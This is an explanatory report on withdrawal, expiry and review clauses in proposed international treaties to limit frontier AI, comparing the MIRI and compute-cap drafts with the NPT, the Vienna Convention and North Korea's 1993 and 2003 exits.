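# Withdrawal, expiry and review clauses in draft international AI agreements

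## What do withdrawal, expiry and review clauses do?

International treaties usually end with articles called final clauses, which cover how states join, amend and leave the treaty. Three kinds of final clause affect how long a state's obligations last. A withdrawal clause sets the terms on which one state may leave (also called denunciation) while the treaty stays in force for the others. A sunset clause ends the treaty, or one of its limits, on a set date unless the parties renew it. A review clause provides for conferences at which the parties examine how the treaty is working. Such a conference does not change the parties' obligations unless they agree to something further.

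Since 2023, several researchers and campaign groups have published draft treaties that would limit or halt the development of advanced AI, usually through a compute cap, which bans training AI systems with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. None of these drafts is in force. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that how such an agreement would loosen or end has had little attention, because the first drafters concentrated on the restrictions. Drafters can model the terms of leaving on the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

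### The three clauses in one treaty

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* contains a version of each clause. Article X(1) lets a single state withdraw. Article X(2) provided for a renewal vote after 25 years, and in May 1995 the parties used it to make the treaty permanent. Article VIII(3) provides for a review conference after five years, and for more at five-year intervals whenever a majority of the parties asks for one. A review conference cannot amend the treaty on its own. Amendments go through a separate procedure, which requires the votes of a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

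A single government can withdraw, but a renewal vote takes a majority. Under a plain sunset clause, the limits end automatically unless governments agree to keep them. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, expired this way after its ten-year term and one five-year extension. Finke recounts that Russia had announced before the expiry that it was suspending its participation. Suspension differs from withdrawal and expiry because the state stops carrying out its obligations without claiming to have left the treaty.

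*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005), a law-review study of how and why states quit agreements, notes that a treaty between two parties ends when either withdraws. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and Russia, for example, ended when the United States withdrew in 2002. An AI agreement between only the United States and China would also end if either country withdrew.

Two other devices are easy to confuse with these clauses. An escape clause lets a state set aside an obligation for a while and remain a member. A relaxation condition, in Finke's terminology, loosens or ends the treaty's limits once it is met. For example, the parties might raise a compute cap once experts agree that a larger system can be made safe. Finke looked at eight earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified criteria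 for ending the whole treaty because its purpose had been met. Those agreements mostly cover cases in which a state wants to leave before then.

### Leaving a treaty and breaking it

Withdrawing from a treaty differs from violating it, and Helfer's article largely argues against grouping the two as "defection", as international relations theorists have often done. A state that withdraws gives public notice in advance and acts within the law. Afterwards, the other parties cannot bring it before a tribunal created by the treaty, or impose the treaty's penalties, for failing to perform obligations it no longer has. They also cannot respond by suspending their own obligations, as international law would allow after a serious breach, because there has been no breach. They can still apply pressure from outside the treaty, for example through trade sanctions, and try to exclude the state from the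 benefits of membership.

A state that withdraws also loses the right to send delegates to the treaty's conferences and to put its own nationals on the bodies that monitor compliance. A state that cheats in secret keeps these rights. Helfer therefore asks why a government would ever leave openly when it could cheat secretly with little risk of detection. Part of his answer is that a threat to leave can force the other states to renegotiate. Another part is that a state that follows the withdrawal procedure and explains itself shows some respect for the rules, and may keep its reputation mostly intact. But he also allows that abandoning a major treaty can do more lasting damage to a state's reputation than breaking one of its articles, so the reputational argument does not settle whether a government will prefer to leave or to cheat.

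A state that tries to withdraw without meeting the terms of the exit clause remains a party, and it is in breach if it stops carrying out its obligations. Much of the argument over particular withdrawals is about whether the state met those terms.

### Leaving the agency

Withdrawing from a treaty is also distinct from withdrawing from the organisation that administers it. The NPT relies on the IAEA, which has its own founding statute and membership. Article III of the NPT requires each state without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, under which inspections and accounting check that nuclear material is not going into weapons. If such a state is also an IAEA member, it is bound by the NPT, the IAEA statute and its safeguards agreement, each of which has its own terms for ending. A state that gave up only its IAEA membership would still be obliged under the NPT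 not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspections.

Other treaties create the organisation and the obligations in the same text, so one withdrawal notice ends both. Governments have used such notices mostly as a bargaining tool. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture body, in the 1970s and 1980s and stopped funding them, then returned after the organisations had changed course. The Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization, UNESCO and the International Labour Organization in the 1950s and later came back. If an AI treaty creates its own inspectorate, a state that is unhappy with the inspectors can put pressure on them only by threatening to leave the treaty's limits as well.

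### Article X(1) of the NPT

The exit clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) sets two conditions and two procedural duties. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) traced its wording to Article IV of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The NPT's drafters kept that text and added two requirements: a withdrawing state must notify the UN Security Council as well as the other parties, and it must give its reasons.

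A state may withdraw "if it decides" that certain events have occurred. Neither the other parties nor the Security Council has a vote. The lawyer Abram Chayes, whom Helfer quotes, wrote in 1972 that under arms control clauses of this kind, the withdrawing party alone decides every question: whether the events are extraordinary, whether they relate to the treaty, and whether they endanger the country.

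The events must be extraordinary, relate to the subject matter of the treaty, and have "jeopardized the supreme interests" of the country. This type of clause is called a supreme-interests clause after that last phrase. On an ordinary reading, a neighbour's secret weapons programme would qualify, but a quarrel over fishing rights would not. In *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, Bunn and Rhinelander (2005) argue from conditions like these that the right is not unconditional. Their point can be reconciled with Chayes's, because the text sets conditions that other governments can cite when they object but gives nobody the authority to rule that a state has failed to meet them.

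A state withdrawing from the NPT must give three months' notice to all the other parties and to the Security Council, and it remains bound by the treaty during that time. Finke's appendix mistakenly lists the NPT's notice period as six months. According to Finke, the Biological Weapons Convention also requires three months' notice, while the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons requires 12. Article XV of one draft AI treaty copies the NPT's withdrawal conditions almost word for word but requires 12 months' notice.

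Finally, the notice must describe the events that the withdrawing state regards as having endangered its supreme interests. Helfer found that the great majority of exit clauses require no justification, and that a typical notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs naming the treaty and the date. Arms control treaties are the main exception. Nobody has to accept the state's reasons, but it must give them in writing to the Security Council, the only UN body that can impose sanctions or authorise force.

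### When the treaty is silent

A drafter can also leave out the exit clause. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for agreements between states, then governs withdrawal.

Article 54 confirms that a state may withdraw as the treaty provides. It adds that, if all the parties agree, they may end the treaty or release one of them at any time. If every party to a compute cap came to believe the danger had passed, they could consult and lift the cap that week, whatever date the treaty set.

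Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the presumption is that no state may withdraw from a treaty that has no provision on ending or leaving it, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) gives the default notice period, where the right exists, as twelve months. A state that wanted to leave an AI treaty with no exit clause would therefore have to prove, from the negotiating record or the nature of the treaty, that withdrawal was allowed, and then wait a year.

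Article 62 lets a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke's example is a country outside the agreement that gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. This example shows how narrow the article is, because nearly everyone who writes about AI agreements has foreseen it, and states would find it hard to call a change unforeseen after their negotiators had discussed it. Huysmans and Crombez add that legal scholars disagree about whether the doctrine is valid and when it applies.

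Under Article 70, withdrawal ends a state's future obligations but does not cancel those already due or excuse earlier violations. A government that trained a forbidden model in March and left the treaty in December would still be responsible for the violation.

Under Article 44, a state that withdraws from a treaty must leave the whole of it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. A state could not, for example, drop the compute cap and keep its right to see inspection reports on its rivals' data centres.

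It is uncertain how far a treaty without a withdrawal clause prevents states from leaving. Helfer says some scholars see withdrawal as an inherent right of states, while others think it violates the basic rule that states must keep their treaties. He thinks their debate has made little progress. State practice is more informative. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, although the UN Charter has no exit clause. Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland had left UNESCO in the 1950s, when its constitution had no exit clause either. All four returned within a few years and accepted the polite fiction that they had only stopped taking part for a time. Some states in this position paid a share of the dues for the missing years. Many lawyers read this as proof that the exits were unlawful. Helfer concludes instead that a government under enough pressure will leave whatever the rule is, so a ban on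 exit may not be the best way to hold a treaty together. After the UNESCO exits, the United States proposed an amendment that gave members an express right to withdraw, and it passed.

### How common exit clauses are, and how often states use them

Most treaties let their parties withdraw. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, Koremenos (2016) found withdrawal provisions in 70 percent of a random sample of international agreements across several subject areas, and escape clauses in 19 percent. Only 13 agreements, around 6 percent of the sample, had neither kind of clause and no limit on their duration. An AI treaty with no exit and no end date would therefore be rare, though not unheard of.

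Notice periods vary widely. Huysmans and Crombez report from the same book that more than half of the agreements in the sample depart from the Vienna Convention's twelve months. Finke cites Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010), which places a four-month notice period at the 28th percentile among 86 agreements. The NPT, the world's main non-proliferation treaty, requires three months' notice, which makes it among the quicker treaties to leave.

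Helfer used records from the UN and other bodies that hold treaties to build a database on multilateral agreements, covering 1945 to 2004. Over that period, states filed 1,547 notices of withdrawal that took effect, compared with 32,021 ratifications, or roughly one exit for every 21 entries. From 1975 onwards, a state left a multilateral treaty about once every ten days. The withdrawal rate relative to the growing total of ratifications stayed level or fell slightly over the last fifty years of the period.

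Exits were concentrated in a small share of treaties. Only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 percent, had lost a member. Helfer infers that a few agreements turn out badly for many members, who then leave in groups. The inference is reasonable, although his count of exits also includes treaties from 1900 onwards, while the treaty figure above covers only those concluded after 1945. Older treaties lose members more often, and 14 percent of those from the first five years after the Second World War had lost at least one. This is partly because a treaty from 1946 had had almost sixty years in which to lose a member, while one from 2001 had had three.

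These numbers are a poor guide to what would happen to a treaty on AI. Many of the exits were clerical, because a state that ratifies a revised labour or shipping convention often has to denounce the old version, and the database counts that as an exit. The data also leave out much that matters politically. Helfer excluded two-party treaties, treaties with no exit clause and notices that a state took back before they took effect, so North Korea's first notice under the NPT, in 1993, would not appear. He also did not count threats to leave, and for this reason believes that exit plays a considerably larger role in diplomacy than his count reflects. Arms control treaties have seen few withdrawals. According to Finke, no state has ever withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, and only North Korea has used Article X of the NPT.

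Governments write these clauses far more often than they use them, which Helfer attributes to their role as insurance. A state that knows it can leave if the agreement goes wrong is more willing to join, and may accept deeper commitments than it otherwise would. After joining, however, each member has less reason to invest in compliance because the others might leave.

### AI diplomacy in 2026

No binding treaty limits frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Finke describes efforts to reach one as still at a very early stage. By Finke's account, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of the leading AI developers, agreed at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that they would favour slower development, but both were worried about whether an international agreement was feasible. In September 2026, twenty countries and the European Union called for oversight of frontier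 models. The United States and China have opened a dialogue on AI, with a further exchange due in November 2026. Neither the call nor the dialogue has yet created an obligation from which a state could withdraw.

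## What do the published AI drafts say about leaving?

At least two of the published drafts have a full withdrawal clause, and both take their ground for leaving from the NPT's supreme-interests clause. They differ mainly in what a departing state must do. The earlier draft requires it to send a letter and wait six months, while the later one requires it to wait a year and give up most of its AI hardware. Even after that, the later draft allows the remaining members to use force against the state if it tries to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task.

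The earlier text is the 2023 compute-cap draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). It would ban AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ operations to develop and require states to regulate those above 10²¹. Miotti modelled it on the NPT, the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention and another 2023 proposal, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after a second state ratified it, so it could start with two parties, and a single withdrawal would then end it.

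Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the later text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), referred to here as the MIRI draft. MIRI expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires members to move all but their smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, governs by consensus, and a Coalition Technical Body (CTB) coordinates the monitoring. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until superintelligence can be built safely, which they think could take decades.

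A third proposal is at an earlier stage. In 2025 the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, published recommendations for a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which it describes as the contours of a possible treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would face audits, and a network of AI safety institutes could pause projects with unacceptable risks. Exit terms would matter a lot under this scheme, because a government would have an immediate reason to leave if its leading company were ordered to pause.

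The Council of Europe (2024), an intergovernmental human rights organisation, has opened a convention on AI for signature. It protects human rights and sets no limit on computing power, but governments have signed it, and it is much easier to leave. Any party may withdraw under each of the four texts below.

| Text | Ground for leaving | Reasons, and who receives the notice | Notice period | Duties on leaving |
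|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT (1968) | Extraordinary events have jeopardized the state's supreme interests | Statement of events, to all parties and the UN Security Council | 3 months | None in the exit clause |
| 2023 compute-cap draft, Article XIII(5) | Same as the NPT | Statement of events, to the UN Secretary-General as depositary | 6 months from receipt | None in the exit clause |
| MIRI draft (2025), Article XV | Same as the NPT | No statement of events; notice to the CTB | 12 months | Cooperate with checks, and remove or disable AI chip clusters and chipmaking equipment; exposure to Protective Actions continues |
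| Council of Europe convention (2024), Article 35 | None needed | No reasons; notice to the organisation's Secretary General | 3 months, then until the first day of the next month | None in the exit clause |

### What the drafters kept from the NPT

Both AI drafts copy the core of Article X(1) almost unchanged, so the withdrawing state alone judges whether events justify its exit. Under an AI treaty, the event a government would most likely cite is evidence that a rival is secretly training a forbidden system. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders would have to weigh, roughly, the risk that a covert project succeeds despite the agreement against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

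Miotti also kept the duty to describe the extraordinary events in writing, but the notice goes to the treaty's depositary, the UN Secretary-General, instead of to every party and the Security Council. The other parties would still find out, since passing on such notices is part of a depositary's job. The Security Council would no longer receive the notice automatically, although any government, or the Secretary-General under the UN Charter, could raise the matter there. The change is odd because Article II of the same draft requires states to report even suspected dangerous AI development to the Council.

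The MIRI draft omits both requirements that the NPT's drafters added to their own model. A withdrawing state notifies the CTB but does not have to say what the extraordinary events were. The notes on the article do not explain the omission. The lack of a stated reason matters because a written reason gives other governments something specific to dispute or put right. If a state wrote that it was leaving because of an undeclared data centre in a neighbouring country, inspectors could visit the site during the notice period, and the state might then take back its notice. Without a stated reason, the other members have to guess what would persuade the state to stay.

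The other parties could try to use Article XI of the MIRI draft to ask a withdrawing state for its reasons, since that state remains a party during its year of notice. Article XI lets any party raise a concern about how another is implementing the agreement, and the other must acknowledge it within 36 hours and give a clarification within five days. But a clause on implementation is a weak basis for demanding the reasons for a lawful exit, and it would be simpler to restore the missing sentence.

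The MIRI draft also has unlimited duration, a provision borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention. It cautions that such treaties may not last, and gives the example of the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles. That treaty had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty's limits either.

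### The Council of Europe's easier exit

Under Article 35 of the Council of Europe's convention, a party may denounce the treaty at any time by notifying the organisation's Secretary General. The party does not have to give reasons or show that extraordinary events have occurred. The denunciation takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the notice was received, so a notice that arrived on 10 January would end the state's obligations on 1 May.

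Such a loose withdrawal clause poses little risk because a departing state would gain little that threatens the others. The Council of Europe convention requires governments to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use. A government could therefore train a very large model for its army without leaving the convention, whereas under a compute cap it might withdraw to do so.

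No state has used the clause, because the convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the organisation. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article from a Hungarian business news site, reports that by September 2026 the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan had signed, but only the European Union had deposited a ratification. The article draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". The convention has the form of a binding treaty, and signing it somewhat improves a government's reputation, but its institutions have not started work.

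Portfolio notes that the Vienna Convention requires signatories, even before they ratify, to refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose. A signatory can end that duty by making clear that it does not intend to become a party. Most of the governments that have signed could therefore leave at present with only a statement and no notice period.

### A year's notice under the MIRI draft

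Leaving the MIRI draft takes much longer. A state remains a party for 12 months after giving notice, still subject to the training limits, chip monitoring and possible short-notice inspections. Scher and colleagues chose a year, also the notice period in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, to allow time for the steps that follow.

During the year, the state must cooperate while the CTB and the members of the Executive Council work to certify that, after leaving, it will be unable to develop, train, further train or deploy dangerous AI systems, including any above the agreement's thresholds. The deployment standard is stricter than the one for members, who may keep running existing AI models. MIRI's *Summary*, an overview of the draft from May 2026, cites a 2025 estimate of about 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the draft's limit. On a literal reading, a state that left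 would have to lose the ability to run any of them. Its businesses and hospitals would have to give up AI services that their competitors in member states could keep, unless they could rent those services from abroad.

The state must also remove its hardware from its territory or make it permanently inoperable. This duty covers every chip cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips for AI, along with equipment that could help to produce superintelligence, such as advanced chipmaking machines. The size limit is low, as 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

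A single small cluster of the state's remaining hardware could break the draft's rule on further training of an existing model, though it would be slow to produce a large new one. An H100 performs at most around 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in AI training. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would reach the draft's limit for further training, 10²³ operations, in about five months. They would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, above which the draft prohibits all training. If the state secretly linked a hundred such clusters, the four-year run would take about two weeks, so inspectors would have to look for scattered chips as well as data centres.

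The state would also keep its researchers and their knowledge. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability to a third each year. After two years of such progress, the small cluster could match the result of its four-year run in a little over five months. The agreement's ban on certain research is meant to prevent this progress, but a state that has left no longer has to observe the ban. A certificate that was accurate on the day the state left would therefore become less reliable every year.

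All this is burdensome but possible for a country with a few data centres, and would be far harder for the countries on which the industry depends. MIRI notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates most AI chips, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. If the Netherlands withdrew, it would have to send its stock of those machines abroad or disable it. The United States would have to dispose of a large part of the world's AI chips, most of which belong to private companies. Article XV does not mention compensation, so each government would have to settle with the owners under its own law.

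The versions of the text differ on who takes charge of the hardware. The 2025 paper places it under control approved by the Executive Council, so the United States and China must both agree. In the version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Article XV leaves the decision to the treaty's international agency. A smaller state might prefer the agency. If the United States or China wanted to leave, the paper's version would require it to negotiate with its main rival over what happens to its own chips. Article XV makes no special provision for a withdrawal by either country.

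It is also unclear whether a state must fulfil these duties in order to leave. Article XV sets out the right to withdraw in its second paragraph and the duties in its third, but does not make the right conditional on the duties. If a state gives notice, refuses to hand over anything and waits for the year to end, then on one reading it has left, and is responsible for a violation it committed while still a member. On another, it has not met the terms of the exit clause, so it remains a party with all its obligations. The second reading would suit the draft's purpose better, and could be secured by adding that withdrawal takes effect only once the CTB has issued its certificate. But then whoever controlled the certificate could keep a state in the agreement indefinitely.

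### Protective Actions against a state that has left

The last condition applies after the year is over. Under the fourth paragraph of Article XV, a state that has withdrawn "remains subject to Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. Article XII sets out these actions.

Any member may take a Protective Action without the Executive Council's prior approval. Except in emergencies, it must first try other approaches, such as trade restrictions, limits on assets, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. If those fail, it may sabotage the project through cyber operations, seize chip clusters or destroy AI hardware by military means. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the member must limit harm to civilians where practical. It may not annex territory or try to change the government. It must also publish a statement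 naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.

The action must end when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, when the state has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the equipment, or when the member that took the action decides that the threat has passed. The Executive Council reviews every case and can call for sanctions against the member responsible if it finds that the action was unnecessary or disproportionate. Unlike the paper's version, *Article XII* on the If Anyone Builds It website also requires the Council to report to a conference of all the parties.

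Article XI lets any party complain that another has misused Protective Actions. A state that has left is no longer a party, so it would have to find a member willing to complain on its behalf.

The trigger for Protective Actions is narrower than the duty to give up hardware. If a former member kept a large cluster and used it to train a drug discovery model above the 10²⁴ limit, it would break its exit duties, but it would not obviously be aiming at superintelligence, so Article XII might not apply. Article XII is also flawed because it authorises action against projects "in violation of" the agreement's articles, and a state outside the agreement cannot violate them. The fourth paragraph of Article XV omits those words, which probably solves the problem for states that have withdrawn, but it does not help with states that never joined.

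### What a treaty can require of a former party

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their exit duties go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. However, they cite a precedent for continued exposure to Protective Actions after withdrawal. In October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on the country even though it had already announced its withdrawal from the NPT.

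The resolution is not enough to support the draft, because it does not establish that the remaining parties to a treaty may enforce it against a state that has left. The Security Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which gives it power to respond to threats to international peace. North Korea, as a UN member, had agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. The sanctions would have had the same legal force if the NPT had never existed. The case therefore establishes only that the Council can still act against a state that has left a treaty.

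The Security Council could respond in the same way to a state that left an AI agreement. But any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom) could veto a resolution against itself or a state it wished to protect.

Without the Security Council, the general law of treaties applies. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it unless that state consents. How this rule affects each duty in the MIRI draft depends on when the duty applies.

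The duties during the notice period are sound, because the withdrawing state is still a party and remains responsible after it leaves for any breach it committed while a party. Any hardware transfer it completes before leaving also stands, because withdrawal does not undo what a state has already done under a treaty. This is a good reason to have chips removed before the state leaves rather than after.

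A treaty can also bind a state after it leaves, provided that the state agreed to this when it joined. Under the Vienna Convention, withdrawal ends a state's future obligations unless the treaty provides otherwise. When a state withdraws from the Energy Charter Treaty, an investment agreement from 1994, the treaty continues to protect existing foreign investments for 20 years. Scher and colleagues do not mention it among their precedents for Article XV, though it is closer to what they want than Resolution 1718.

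The draft's own wording is weaker. It describes a state that has withdrawn as a non-party that "remains subject to" Protective Actions, but Article XV contains no promise by that state to refrain from building superintelligence after it leaves. The remaining members could argue that the state accepted this arrangement by joining, and the state would reply that its consent ended with its membership. A clause modelled on the Energy Charter Treaty would avoid the argument by stating that the ban on superintelligence continues for, say, 20 years after withdrawal. It would also make the right to withdraw worth much less, since the state would still be bound by the main obligation but have no say in the agreement.

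Better drafting cannot solve the separate problem of the use of force. The UN Charter prohibits force between states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and it prevails over any conflicting treaty. Article XII relies on self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter, on the grounds that the speed of the threat may require a state to act first. But Article 51 refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack. Some governments and lawyers extend it to imminent attacks, but very few would extend it to a training run in a data centre. Nor can states widen the exception by agreeing among themselves that such a run threatens them all.

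The paper also cites past operations as precedents for Article XII, including the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases are evidence that governments will use sabotage and force to stop a weapons programme, but poor evidence that the law allows it. They also have little to do with withdrawal, since Iran was a party to the NPT throughout.

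Scher and colleagues would probably not regard this as fatal. They write that states will protect themselves whatever a treaty provides, and that they made the threat explicit because clear incentives deter better. They also expect the text to influence how members behave, since members promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as a provocation or retaliate for it. A promise between members raises few problems under Article 34. If China disabled a data centre in a country that had withdrawn, the United States would be bound by its promise not to retaliate, but the country itself and any ally outside the agreement would not be.

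### Hardware barriers to leaving

The paper lists three physical measures that negotiators could add, because a legal duty can fail when a state refuses to comply. The draft includes none of them, and the paper describes it as keeping to minimal methods of deterrence.

Under the first, American and Chinese officials would install shut-off switches in each other's chip clusters, and either government could permanently disable the other's machines. A state that announced its withdrawal and refused to hand over its chips could lose them within minutes. But a government might also use the switch in a crisis unrelated to AI, such as a confrontation over Taiwan, and by then hospitals, banks and power companies may rely on the same clusters. Each side would also worry that a third party could hack the switches.

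Under multi-party licensing, by contrast, chips stop unless someone acts. Manufacturers would build a lock into every new AI chip, and the chip would need regular approval from several governments to keep running. If a state left, the others would stop approving its licences and its chips would stop working. This seems less dangerous than a switch, because if each approval lasted several months, a government that withheld one in anger would have time to reconsider before any chips stopped. Very short licences would remove that advantage. Existing chips would also lack the locks, and according to the same paper, monitoring only new chips would not be enough.

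Members could also place their most important AI infrastructure in third countries. If a member withdrew, the host could confiscate or destroy the equipment. This arrangement needs no new technology, and the withdrawing state would have no physical control over the machines. But the United States and China would both have to trust the same host to act against either of them, and the host might have its own reasons to delay, or might withdraw too.

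All three methods are attractive because they do not depend on what a former party owes the others. A chip without a licence stops working whether or not the withdrawal was lawful. But the methods are further from being usable than the notes on Article XV suggest. In those notes, Scher and colleagues write that methods of this sort are available or would need only a little investment in technology. In the main part of the paper, they say that technical solutions such as remote checks on chips are at an early stage, and warn that owners could probably get round them if nobody knew where the chips were. An owner could, for instance, decline to install an update. A state preparing to leave would have a strong reason to try this, and at least a year to do it.

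### How confident the authors are

In an online discussion, a critic called these terms "undercooked". One of the draft's authors replied that the team had no particular expertise in this area and that negotiators would probably argue over it at length, and admitted to having little confidence in the specific terms.

The critic also objected more broadly that no superpower would hand power to a body if, once the scheme worked, it could never take that power back. The author answered that the draft assumes leaders who already fear superintelligence. In that world, members would keep AI chips away from everyone else. A government could join and have chips for running existing models, or stay out and either go without or risk having its projects disrupted. Leaving would then have little appeal, whatever the exit clause required. The version of the draft on the If Anyone Builds It website makes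 this bargain explicit in *Article I*, which allows only parties to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

This answer is persuasive for a country that imports all its chips. It is much less persuasive for the United States or China, because the threat to cut off a departing state depends on those two carrying it out. The answer also depends on leaders remaining afraid. A government is most likely to withdraw after an election or a change of leadership brings in people who think the danger was exaggerated, and they would see access to the chips and models that the agreement forbids as a reason to leave.

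## What did North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT show?

North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and it did so twice. In 1993 it gave notice, then halted the process a day before the notice took effect. In 2003 it said it was leaving, with one day's warning, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. Governments have never agreed on whether it is still a party. The case is the closest there has been to a test of how an exit clause works when a state uses it to escape inspection.

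### From accession to the first notice

North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. The treaty gives a new member about 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea took more than six years, until 10 April 1992. By then it was running a small reactor at Yongbyon and had begun building a plant that could separate plutonium from spent fuel.

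In May 1992 North Korea declared its nuclear material, and inspectors compared the declaration with their own samples. The declared plutonium did not match the waste left over from separating it, which suggested the country had more plutonium than it admitted. The inspectors asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection, a procedure in the safeguards agreement for gaining further access. The agency's Board of Governors endorsed the demand on 25 February, according to a history of the IAEA on a United Nations website. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

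At that point the inspectors suspected a violation, but the Board had not yet found one. Twenty days later, on 1 April, the Board declared North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, according to an IAEA document, and reported the matter to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council adopted Resolution 825 by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and admit the inspectors, but set no penalty for refusing.

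*NPT Withdrawal*, a second 2005 article by Bunn and Rhinelander, explains the mild wording. The Security Council's other four permanent members and most of its elected ones seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and make no weapons, but China would not agree. The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which agreed on 11 June to suspend the "effectuation" of its withdrawal, one day before it was due to take effect. Bunn and Rhinelander credit this to a visit by former president Jimmy Carter, but he went to Pyongyang a year later, in June 1994, during the next crisis.

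### The freeze and the second exit

The suspension kept North Korea in the treaty without restoring full inspections. North Korea let inspectors maintain their cameras and seals but do little else, and by December 1993 Blix was telling the Board that this gave no meaningful assurance. In May 1994 North Korea hurriedly unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that prevented the IAEA from working out how much plutonium the reactor might have produced. The Board suspended all technical aid except medical projects on 10 June, and three days later North Korea left the IAEA. The agency considered North Korea still bound by the safeguards agreement, but North Korea claimed that its special position meant it no longer had to let inspectors do their work.

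By then, the United States was preparing to attack the reactor and the plutonium plant. Carter's visit reopened talks, and on 21 October 1994 the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, the agreement required North Korea to freeze its reactors under IAEA monitoring and remain a party to the NPT. In return, it would receive two modern power reactors by 2003. North Korea could delay full compliance with the safeguards agreement until a significant portion of the reactor project was complete.

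North Korea was therefore a member for eight years without ever accounting for its plutonium. The IAEA held 17 rounds of technical talks with it and made no progress on the main issues. The new reactors were also behind schedule. The consortium in charge did not expect to deliver the first key nuclear parts until mid-2005, so North Korea could put off full compliance until then.

The arrangement collapsed in October 2002, when the United States announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged a secret programme to enrich uranium. The consortium stopped delivering heavy fuel oil from December. North Korea began cutting seals and disabling cameras on 22 December, and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT only after these steps, on 10 January 2003, with effect from the next day. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says It Will Withdraw From Global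 Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2003) quoted North Korea's assurance that it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons", but the country tested one on 9 October 2006.

### Was the withdrawal valid?

According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*, North Korea argued that it needed to give only one more day's notice in 2003, because it had given notice in March 1993 and used all but one day of the three-month notice period.

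Article X does not mention suspending a notice of withdrawal. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but has no rule for pausing one. If North Korea revoked its notice in 1993, it needed a new one in 2003. If the notice was only suspended, then any state could file one, suspend it on the last day and keep the option of leaving on a day's notice indefinitely, and the notice period would no longer protect the other parties. North Korea had also promised in 1994 to remain a party, which is hard to reconcile with a withdrawal that was still one day from completion. However, the United States had settled for a suspension in 1993, which makes it awkward to insist afterwards that the suspension was a revocation.

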